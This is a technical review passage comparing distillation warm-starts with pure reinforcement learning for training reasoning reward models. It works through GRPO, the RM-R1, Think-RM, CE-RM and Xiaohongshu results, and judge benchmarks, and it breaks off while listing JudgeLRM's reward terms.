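# Distilled warm-start versus pure reinforcement learning for reasoning reward models

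## How reasoning judges are trained, and the choice of starting point

A reward model scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to give answers that score well. Developers need one because much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tact or a sensible refusal, can't be checked against an answer key. A reasoning reward model, or judge, is a newer kind of reward model that is itself a language model. It reads a prompt and two candidate answers, writes out its reasoning, and then states which answer is better. The written reasoning is called the trace, and the final choice is called the verdict.

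Developers train these judges mainly by reinforcement learning (RL). The judge produces many verdicts on pairs of answers where the better answer is already known, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more likely. Developers agree much less about what should come before RL. Some first train the judge to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, the teacher, while others start RL immediately. Others begin with a model that already reasons at length about mathematics and code, or fine-tune the judge on the best of its own outputs. The choice affects cost and accuracy, and it may affect bias, since a judge that copies a teacher's reasoning could also copy the teacher's mistakes.

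### From preference pairs to judges that reason

Reasoning judges are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better one. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a person sees both answers and picks one. The labels are noisy. On some older human datasets, annotators disagree so often that no reward model can exceed 60 to 70% accuracy.

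The classic reward model is scalar, meaning that it outputs one number. Developers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, and fit the scores to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is the preferred one.

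Scalar models take little compute to run, but they give a score without an explanation, and the score can depend on the wrong features. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. One scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, which says the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong. A longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66, the highest score of the three.

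A generative reward model keeps the ordinary text output and writes its judgment in words. The simplest version needs only a prompt and no training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek used its general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 this way to label data. The company prompted the model to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with it, correct any mistakes, and then choose one of five labels running from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better". It ran every pair four times, shuffling the order of the answers, because a model's verdict depends partly on which answer comes first.

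These prompted judgments are often shallow. A reasoning judge is a generative reward model whose training is meant to make its reasoning trace longer and more useful, so that the verdict depends on it.

### What the two kinds of training reward

Let l be the label of a pair (a or b) and let the judge, with parameters θ, write a judgment that ends in a verdict l̂. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, a judge that learns from a teacher before RL, write the goal as:

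$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat{l} = l)\,\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, so the expectation is the probability of a correct verdict, averaged over the pairs and the randomness in the judge's sampling. The formula does not include the trace, so a careful argument and a careless one score the same if both reach the correct verdict.

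Supervised fine-tuning works on the trace directly. The developer collects traces, each ending in a verdict, and trains the judge to reproduce them by minimising:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

Here x holds the prompt and both answers, y is the target trace with its verdict, and y_t is the token (a word or piece of a word) at position t. The loss is low when the judge assigns high probability to each token of the target, given the tokens before it. Training on targets from a stronger model is called distillation.

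The distillation loss weights every token equally. In a 500-token trace, the verdict might be one or two tokens, and the rest are the teacher's criteria, order of argument and phrasing. The student therefore learns much more about how the teacher judges than about which verdicts it reaches. RL provides far less information per example, only whether the verdict was right or wrong, but that information is about the judge's own attempts. Much of the disagreement over starting points stems from this difference.

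### GRPO with one worked group

The usual algorithm for the RL stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of outputs for the same question and compares each with the others. The advantage of output i, which sets how strongly training pushes it up or down, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

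$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge generates eight judgments on one preference pair, and six give the correct verdict. Each correct verdict earns a reward of +1, and each wrong one earns −1.

- The mean is (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.
- The six right judgments sit 0.5 above the mean and the two wrong ones 1.5 below it. The average squared distance is (6 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25) / 8 = 0.75, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.87.
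- Each right judgment gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

The update then makes every token in the six right judgments somewhat more likely and every token in the two wrong ones much less likely. Training limits how much one update can change these probabilities. All tokens in a judgment share one advantage, so a bad argument that happened to reach the right verdict is reinforced as strongly as a good one.

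If all eight verdicts are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are therefore zero. The same happens when all eight verdicts are wrong, so the judge learns only from pairs that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

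On a hard mathematics problem, a weak model may fail every attempt, and RL cannot improve it unless earlier training has made some successes possible. A judge has only two possible verdicts, so even one that guesses at random will give a mix of right and wrong verdicts in more than 99% of groups of eight samples. RL can therefore start without a supervised stage, unless the judge is consistently wrong about a pair. But once the judge is right 95% of the time on a pair, about two groups in three are unanimous and contribute nothing to training.

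Nathan Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree. If seven of eight verdicts are right, the wrong one gets −2.65, while an even split gives only +1 and −1. Some later variants leave out the division, but this also gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct attempts.

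Training also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the judge's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Chen and colleagues use the checkpoint from which RL began as the reference. That starting point determines the first judgments that RL has to choose among, and the penalty keeps pulling the judge back towards it. The pull need not be permanent, because the reference can be updated during training. DeepSeek replaced it with the latest model every 400 steps when training its own reasoning models.

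### Four recipes

Most published judges are trained from one of four combinations of starting model and supervised stage. The starting model is either an instruction checkpoint, which is tuned to follow instructions but has no special training in long reasoning, or a reasoning checkpoint, which already has that training through distillation or RL.

| Recipe | Starting model | Supervised judging stage before RL |
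|---|---|---|
| Distil, then RL | Instruction checkpoint | Yes, on a teacher's traces |
| RL-only | Instruction checkpoint | None |
| RL from a reasoning checkpoint | Reasoning checkpoint | None |
| Own filtered outputs, then RL | Usually an instruction checkpoint | Yes, on the judge's own traces that reached the right verdict |

The last recipe uses what *DeepSeekMath* calls rejection sampling fine-tuning, which samples outputs from a model, keeps those with correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. It uses no teacher, and unlike GRPO, it discards wrong outputs instead of training the model to make them less likely.

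The recipes are less distinct than the table suggests. Many reasoning checkpoints, including the DeepSeek-R1-distilled models that some judges start from, learned to reason from a teacher model's outputs. Those outputs were solutions to problems and general answers, and weren't designed to teach judging. A judge trained from such a checkpoint with RL alone therefore still relies on distillation, though not on distilled judgments.

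"Cold start" has two opposite meanings in this literature. Chen and colleagues use "Cold Start RL" for RL with no distillation before it, and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise uses "cold-start approach" for training that goes straight to RL. *DeepSeek-R1* uses "cold start" for the supervised stage before RL, as does *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Two papers can therefore both report that a cold start helped while describing opposite training methods. The terms "warm start", meaning any supervised fine-tuning on judging data before RL, and "RL-only", meaning RL without that fine-tuning, avoid this ambiguity.

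### Where the question came from

The argument over how to train judges repeats an earlier one about reasoning models in general, which DeepSeek started in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1*. The paper reports three experiments that people on both sides still cite. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

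In its first experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large pretrained model, with no supervised stage. DeepSeek left out human examples on the hypothesis that they would narrow what the model could discover. The reward came from simple rules, which mostly checked whether the final answer was correct. Over training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew longer as it began to check and revise its own work. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

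The second model, R1, began with a small supervised stage on a few thousand examples. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero rather than a stronger teacher, kept the readable ones with correct answers, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. Of the four recipes, this most resembles training on a model's own filtered outputs, but with heavy editing added. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the supervised stage as a way to set the format and stabilise training, whereas DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven".

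The warm-start checkpoint followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7 against 46.6 on IFEval, a test of instruction following) but did worse on AIME, scoring 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small size of the supervised dataset. RL raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and another round of supervised training and RL brought the finished R1 to 79.8%. This warm start mostly improved readability and instruction following, and the later RL recovered the reasoning performance.

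The third experiment instead favors distillation. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, and separately ran RL for more than 10,000 steps on one of them, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME and the RL version 47.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, the scores were 57.2% and 40.2%. DeepSeek concluded that small models do better when distilled from a strong model than when trained with large-scale RL, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a recent review, repeats the finding. Most judges are small models in this sense, which is one reason to expect distillation to help them.

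DeepSeek's comparison of distillation alone with RL alone is weaker evidence about judges than it looks. DeepSeek ran no RL on the distilled models, although it expected this to improve them substantially, so the comparison doesn't show whether distillation followed by RL beats RL alone, which is the open question for judges. The RL run also started from a raw base model, while an RL-only judge normally starts from an instruction-tuned checkpoint that can already follow a format. And a model is much less likely to solve a competition problem by chance than to pick the correct answer out of two.

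DeepSeek's results with RL on smaller models were mixed. Early trials on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains, and outputs became repetitive as they grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. DeepSeek chose that base because it was released before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included traces from such models. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, was trained on web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even R1-Zero may have learned something indirectly from a teacher.

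An earlier result from *DeepSeekMath* suggests why the starting point might matter a great deal. RL made the most common answer among several samples correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The paper interprets this as RL making the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, without adding new ability. If the same holds for judges, RL can only select among ways of judging that the starting checkpoint already sometimes produces, so new ones would have to be added during the warm start. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained on a narrow set of questions, so it is little more than a reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

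### How researchers test judges

Most of the evidence on starting points is accuracy on a few public benchmarks. These benchmarks contain different proportions of mathematics and code, which can bias a comparison, because a checkpoint trained on mathematics and code has an advantage wherever judging an answer requires solving the problem.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, covers chat, harder chat with trick questions, safety and reasoning. The reasoning section is entirely mathematics and code. It holds 1,431 of the 2,985 pairs but counts no more than any other section in the overall score. Strong models now do well on RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

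RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and ignores style. The same model wrote the right and wrong answers for most items, and each answer comes in a short, a long and a formatted version. Liu and colleagues found that even a leading scalar model was right only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance, when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. The benchmark leans towards mathematics and code, which make up two of its four domains and 757 of its 1,327 prompts.

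The RMB benchmark (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, is built from real users' requests in 49 everyday scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness. It includes both pairs and "best-of-N" lists, in which the judge must rank one good answer above several worse ones. The labels come from GPT-4, and human annotators agreed with them on only 75 to 78% of a checked sample. A high score on RMB therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4, which matters when a judge has learned from a teacher model whose judgments resemble GPT-4's.

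*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts that researchers often report separately. The first contains 16,038 human votes, covering many kinds of requests, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The second tests whether a judge can identify correct answers to questions from five standard benchmarks, one each for mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and instruction following.

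*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a small, hard benchmark of 350 answer pairs, in which one answer is objectively right and the other contains a subtle error. Of these pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning puzzles, 56 mathematics and 42 coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders and fails a pair if its two verdicts conflict. Style and taste matter little, so JudgeBench favours judges that can solve problems. Work as recent as *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) still uses it alongside RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB.

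## The case for distilling first

An instruction checkpoint may rarely consider factual accuracy when it compares two medical answers. The case for distilling first is that a stronger model can demonstrate such missing habits in a few thousand examples, and that RL can then refine them.

Chen and colleagues, who presented RM-R1 at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, make the most detailed case for distilling first. RM-R1 is a family of judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The team worries mainly about rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria for grading an answer, such as accuracy or clarity. They think weaker models trained with RL alone often never find good rubrics for chat questions, and that small models have the most trouble. They worry less about mathematics and code, where a judge can solve the problem itself and check both answers against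 its own solution.

The paper argues that distillation isn't enough by itself either. A distilled judge tends to overfit to patterns in the teacher's traces, and the paper adds a formal argument that filtered teacher data contains too few cases in which a shortcut fails. Its recipe applies RL after distillation to correct for this.

### RM-R1's training pipeline

The training data contains about 72,000 preference pairs. Most come from Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a public collection covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. The team removed one source that made up about 30% of the collection, because its rejected answers always contained a formatting token that the preferred answers lacked. A judge could have learned to detect the token instead of evaluating the answers. The team then added 8,000 coding pairs, built by planting bugs in working code, and 10,000 mathematics pairs.

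About 8,700 of the pairs go to distillation, which works as follows.

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads a prompt and its two answers, then writes a trace that ends in a verdict.
2. The team compares the verdict with the label. Claude gets about 25% of the pairs wrong, mostly harder chat pairs.
3. For each of those pairs, OpenAI's o3 receives the original prompt, Claude's faulty trace and the correct verdict, and writes a new trace that reaches that verdict.
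4. The student model trains on all the traces for a single pass, in batches of 128, which comes to about 68 updates.

The team chose this order after reading samples from Claude and o3. Claude did well on easier tasks and its samples took safety into account, while o3 did better on hard tasks but its samples tended to favor helpfulness over safety.

The drawback of the third step is that o3 is told which answer should win before it rewrites a trace, so it only has to justify the verdict, not reach it. Roughly 2,200 of the 8,700 traces are such justifications. Some may give reasons that would not have led anyone to the verdict without the label, and where the label is wrong, o3 will argue for the worse answer. Dropping every pair that the teacher gets wrong would avoid this, but it would also remove many of the hard chat pairs, which is where the team thinks the student most needs help. The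 paper doesn't compare the two options.

The remaining 64,000 pairs are used for RL. The judge writes seven judgments for each pair, and GRPO rewards each one with +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for following the output format, but this made no significant difference, they think because the distilled model had already learned the format.

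Throughout, the judge uses a prompt that the team calls "chain-of-rubrics". The prompt's first instruction is to sort the question into one of two types.

- **Reasoning** covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of deduction. The judge solves the problem first, then evaluates both answers for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, with its own solution as a reference.
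- **Chat** covers open-ended conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests. The judge writes a rubric for this particular question, gives each criterion a weight, explains its choice, and then compares the answers on each criterion.

In both cases the judge quotes or summarises the answers as it goes and ends with its verdict. An RL-only judge can use the prompt too, so prompting alone provides some of the structure that distillation might teach.

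### What distillation added at 32 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their recipe on Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. Starting from the original model, they added one component at a time and measured accuracy on RewardBench after each.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
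| RL-only, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| RL-only, with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| RL-only, with rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Distillation, then RL (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

The full recipe gains 5.6 points over the untrained model. RL with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 points, asking for rubrics adds 0.6, sorting the questions by type adds 0.7, and distillation adds 0.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that RL alone is "insufficient", and on the project's web page they call both the sorting and the distillation "crucial".

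The results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. The paper calls the RL-only improvement on hard chat and reasoning tasks slight, but the gains are 7.2 and 8.1 points. RL-only training falls 1.9 points short of RM-R1 when the judge uses the plain prompt, but only 0.6 points short with the better prompt. Only the 0.6-point gap measures what distillation contributes.

The gap also varies by section. Compared with the best RL-only judge, RM-R1 is 3.0 points better on Chat, 0.5 better on Chat Hard and 0.3 better on Safety, but 1.1 points worse on Reasoning. Without Chat, distillation would have slightly lowered the average. Chat has only 358 pairs, so a 3.0-point gain is about 11 pairs. Reasoning has four times as many, so a 1.1-point loss is about 16 pairs if all pairs count equally. The two judges therefore get about the same number right overall, and RM-R1 has the higher average because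 the four sections are weighted equally.

The Chat gain also mostly reverses a loss from RL. The untrained model scored 95.8 on this section, the best RL-only judge scored 92.3, and distillation brought the score back to 95.3. Protecting a model's existing judgment on ordinary conversation could be a real benefit of a warm start. Chen and colleagues describe a different benefit, which is finding rubrics that a weaker model would never have found. If better rubrics were the explanation, they would probably raise the Chat Hard score too, but the gain there is about two pairs out of 456.

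The paper reports no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars for these results. A rough calculation that treats the two judges' scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the 0.6-point difference. The actual standard error on this benchmark is probably smaller, because both judges saw the same pairs and would tend to make the same mistakes. But the calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could easily be a few tenths of a point.

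Another experiment in the paper includes a version of the same 32B model whose training stopped after distillation. Together with the results above, this gives RewardBench scores for all four combinations of the two stages.

| | No RL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **No distillation** | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| **Distillation** | 89.0 | 91.4 |

Distillation improves a judge's score by 3.2 points without RL and 0.6 points with it. On this benchmark, the two stages mostly provide the same improvement, so each appears to help more when it is added first. RL alone beats distillation alone by 1.8 points, although some of this gap may come from the much larger amount of data used for RL.

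The difference in rewards is a minor confound. The plain RL-only run used a different reward, with one point for a correct verdict and another for correct formatting. The other two RL-only runs presumably kept it, since the paper describes them only by their new prompts. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of +1 and −1. The formatting point cancels out whenever every judgment in a group follows the format. The choice of reward should therefore matter only while the judge still makes formatting mistakes.

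Model size is a bigger gap in the evidence. The claim about rubrics mainly concerns small models, but the ablation used the largest model in the family, where distillation should help least if the claim is right. The results in the table are consistent with a large effect at 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues found that their full recipe improves larger models more than smaller ones, but without RL-only judges at each size, this result doesn't show how the value of distillation changes with model size.

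An experiment outside judging may indicate what happens at smaller sizes. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes training three Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems in Swahili, using GRPO with and without a supervised stage first. The supervised stage added 6.4 points at 8 billion parameters, 12.0 at 14 billion and only 2.0 at 32 billion. GRPO alone improved the 14B model by just 0.8 points. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that smaller models struggle to learn the output format, the language and better reasoning all at once. Each figure comes from a single run, and solving problems in Swahili is harder than choosing between two answers. Still, the pattern fits Chen and colleagues' claim, and it is a reason not to apply their 32B result to small judges.

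### Training curves and a medical question

Chen and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence from their 14B model, the first of which is a pair of training curves. With RL alone, the judge's responses grew steadily longer as it learned to reason, but training became unstable near the end and the reward fell sharply. After distillation, the judge wrote long responses from the start, then shortened them for a while before lengthening them again, and the reward rose smoothly throughout.

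Stability is a practical advantage, since an unstable run wastes expensive computing time. But these are single runs, and a developer can usually return to a checkpoint saved before a collapse. The paper suggests overfitting as a possible cause of the drop. If the curve shows reward on the training pairs, overfitting isn't an obvious explanation, because an overfitted model normally keeps doing well on its training data. A learning rate that was too high for this starting point would explain the drop equally well. The paper doesn't report benchmark scores for the 14B RL-only judge, so it's hard to say how much the instability reduced accuracy.

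The other evidence is an example in which two chatbots answer a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Chatbot A gives a bare list of eleven symptoms, including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and vision loss. Chatbot B explains seven symptoms in full sentences and recommends seeing a healthcare provider.

The RL-only judge writes a rubric that weights relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It prefers A, whose list it rates as comprehensive and well organised, but does not check whether the symptoms are correct. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It judges skin lesions and vision loss to be atypical of the disease and chooses B, the response the label marks as correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the better rubric to knowledge gained during distillation.

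Accuracy belongs in a rubric for a medical question, so the example illustrates the kind of failure that worries them. But RM-R1's medical reasoning is unreliable here. Vision problems are a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can damage the retina. RM-R1 also fails to flag B's claim that the disease causes dark patches on the skin, and it gives A no credit for listing jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which are common symptoms that B omits. Distillation trained this judge to rank accuracy first, but in this example the judge doesn't check accuracy well.

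A single example can't show how often either judge writes a poor rubric. A better test, which the paper doesn't include, would have people rate both judges' rubrics for a few hundred chat questions without knowing which judge wrote which.

### Reasoning traces compared with bare verdicts

Chen and colleagues also compare their recipe with fine-tuning the model to output only the correct verdict, without any reasoning. This experiment again uses the 32B model and covers three benchmarks.

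| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdicts, distillation pairs only | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distillation only | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
| Bare verdicts, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distillation, then bare verdicts | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distillation, then RL (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

This is better evidence for distillation than the ablation is. On the same small set of pairs, learning from traces beats learning from bare verdicts by 2.6 points. The distilled model also beats a model that learned bare verdicts from about eight times as many pairs. If the distilled model then trains on bare verdicts, it loses most of its advantage and its RMB score drops from 72.0 to 65.4. If it trains with RL instead, it keeps the advantage and its average rises by 2.0 points.

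The comparison shows that a judge does better when it learns to reason. RL-only judges also learn to reason, but the five rows don't include one, so the experiment doesn't show whether a teacher has to supply the reasoning.

The paper reports RL-only results only on RewardBench, which hardly distinguishes between these methods. A model that outputs bare verdicts scores 90.9 there, slightly more than the best RL-only judge and only half a point less than RM-R1. On RMB, judges that reason score 5 to 8 points higher than those that don't, so an RL-only score on RMB would be more informative than any RewardBench result. If the RL-only judge scored about 66, distillation would be very valuable, and if it scored about 73, distillation would add almost nothing. RMB takes its labels from GPT-4, though, so even a large gap might partly reflect preferences that GPT-4 shares with Claude and o3.

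### Copying long reasoning

Besides better rubrics, a teacher might supply longer reasoning traces. In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason for thousands of tokens, at a time when generative judges typically wrote only a few hundred. They argue that a short trace leaves too little room to follow a long conversation or find one false statement in an otherwise good answer. In a longer trace, the judge can review its own argument, consider what would happen if a user followed the advice, or try another way of solving a problem.

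Hong and colleagues used QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, as the teacher. It judged each of the roughly 10,000 human-labeled pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference ten times. They discarded the pairs it got wrong all ten times and, for each remaining pair, kept the longest trace that reached the right verdict. They fine-tuned on the resulting set of about 6,000 examples, then trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct verdicts.

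They also trained a comparison model on the same pairs with the same teacher, but used only the short explanations that QwQ-32B writes after it finishes thinking. This isolates the effect of copying the long reasoning.

| Training | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average length on RM-Bench (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 71.0 | 63.8 | 344 |
| Teacher's short explanations | 76.1 | 78.3 | 67.5 | 401 |
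| Teacher's long traces | 74.9 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Teacher's long traces, then RL | 81.5 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

On the two benchmarks that differ from the training data, long traces scored 7 to 8 points higher than short explanations. Extra computation during judging doesn't explain the gap. When the model with short explanations judged each RM-Bench pair 16 times and took a majority vote, it used about 6,300 tokens and scored only 68.6%. A single long trace scored higher with half as many tokens.

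Hong and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on the longest correct trace for each pair with fine-tuning on the shortest. The longest traces gave higher accuracy on every benchmark but also led to longer outputs. Both versions covered the same pairs, so the difficulty of the pairs can't explain the result. However, the model fine-tuned on the longest traces trained on many more tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

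RL added almost 7 points on HelpSteer2, which resembles the training data, but only about 1 point on RewardBench and none on RM-Bench. It also shortened the traces on those last two benchmarks, by more than a third on one and almost half on the other. Hong and colleagues expected some shortening because QwQ-32B was never trained specifically as a judge and its traces contain many redundant steps.

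Distillation provides nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench here, but almost none in Chen and colleagues' ablation. These results are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured distillation first, before any RL, and Chen and colleagues measured it last. *Think-RM* doesn't report results for an RL-only judge. An 8B model might have learned to write long, useful traces from RL alone, as the 14B judge in Chen and colleagues' training curves began to do before its run became unstable. The *Think-RM* results are therefore good evidence that a developer who distils should copy long traces, but weaker evidence that a developer should distil in the first place.

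### Teaching a procedure

Some developers use a warm start mainly to teach the judge an unusual procedure. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CE-RM*, built a 4-billion-parameter judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. It writes its criteria from the user's question alone, then applies them to every answer. This keeps its standards the same across answers, but an ordinary instruction-tuned checkpoint has not been trained specifically to do this.

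Hu and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the teacher and filtered its training examples unusually strictly. For each question, the teacher wrote three sets of criteria and used each set to score the better and worse answers three times each. The team kept a question only if, in all 27 comparisons between scores under the same criteria, the better answer scored higher. They then kept the set of criteria that gave the most consistent scores, along with the evaluation that gave the median of its three scores. About 2,200 examples remained. Each contains only one of the two answers, so that the model could see the same questions again during RL without knowing which answer was better.

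Average accuracy on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench rose from 72.8% before training to 76.5% after the warm start and 81.1% after RL on about 5,700 pairs. Scores also became more consistent. When the judge scored the same answer four times under different sets of criteria, the variance fell from 1.42 before training to 0.89 after the warm start and 0.44 after RL.

In one test, the team had the warm-started model write the rubric criteria and the final model apply them. Accuracy was 80.0%, only 1.1 points lower than when the final model did both. Most of the improvement during RL therefore came from applying criteria better, since the criteria were already nearly good enough when RL began. Chen and colleagues would predict this result if distillation supplies the rubrics, but it could also occur if the instruction checkpoint could write decent criteria before any training. Testing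 the untrained model's criteria in the same way would help distinguish these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that case.

The most direct report of RL failing without a warm start comes from industry. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for the search engine of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. The judge reads a search query and a post and gives the post one of five relevance labels. Its prompt requires it to make a general comparison of the query and the post, then apply the company's special rules to find the highest label the post could deserve, and finally reflect and decide. It has to write down a score after each of these three steps.

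When Zeng and colleagues applied RL directly, the judge's reasoning was unstable and often did not follow the three steps. They call this a preliminary finding and give no figures for it. In response, they had DeepSeek-R1 write traces in the three-step format, kept those whose final label matched the human annotators' label, and fine-tuned a 32B model on 150,000 of them.

The distilled model was a poor judge, choosing the right label only 59.4% of the time on a random sample of searches, compared with 78.6% for a model trained to output labels without reasoning. Using 500,000 traces raised the distilled model's accuracy to just 63.1%. RL on another 50,000 pairs raised the accuracy of the version distilled on 150,000 traces to 80.9%, or 81.2% when the team gave each of the three steps separate credit. On rare searches, the best RL-trained judge and the labels-only model were practically tied,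 at 77.7%.

These results reverse Chen and colleagues' finding that distillation alone beat bare verdicts. The quality of the teacher is a likely reason. Claude agreed with about 75% of the labels in RM-R1's distillation set, and o3 rewrote the rest. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher here, chose the right one of five relevance labels only 49.3% of the time, even with Xiaohongshu's rules in its prompt, because the task depends on one company's conventions. It had little skill at this kind of judging to pass on, but it could teach the three-step format, which was enough for RL to later add more than 20 points.

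If the main benefit of distilling first is that the judge learns the format, a developer may have cheaper ways to teach it, such as a formatting reward. Zeng and colleagues' reward depended only on the final label, so a judge was not penalized for skipping the steps. Chen and colleagues gave their plain RL-only judge a point for correct formatting. In the sickle-cell example, their 14B RL-only judge sorted the question, wrote a weighted rubric and compared the answers in the required order without having seen a teacher's trace. Xiaohongshu's prompt has many special rules and intermediate scores, which make it harder to follow, and a formatting reward might not have been enough there. But trying a formatting reward first costs almost nothing compared with paying a stronger model for 150,000 traces.

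## The case for reinforcement learning straight from an instruction-tuned model

An instruction-tuned model can already compare two answers, even if badly, so RL has something to improve from the first step. Supporters of RL-only training think the label on each pair is then all the guidance a judge needs. If solving a problem before grading it leads to more correct verdicts, RL will reinforce that habit without a teacher to demonstrate it. The judge also settles on reasoning that works for a model of its own size, which may differ from what works for a much larger one.

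Proponents of pure RL also distrust imitation, because distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's words whether or not it can do the work those words describe. A small model can learn to write that it has checked every date in an answer without learning to check dates. During distillation, the student also continues only the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add in *J4R* that the teacher limits what a student can learn by copying. In RL, label quality sets the limit instead.

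A concern is that RL can only reinforce reasoning that the instruction-tuned model already produces occasionally. Experiments are needed to find out how good a judge this can produce.

### JudgeLRM and its supervised baseline

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) at the National University of Singapore, a separate group from the RM-R1 team, ran an early test in *JudgeLRM*. They trained the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct with GRPO alone, making one pass through the training set of JudgeLM, an earlier judge. That set contains 100,000 examples with scores from GPT-4. JudgeLRM reasons first and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. Its reward has four parts.

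- **Format:** 1 point for correct formatting, −0.5 for scores outside the range, and −1 for severe errors.
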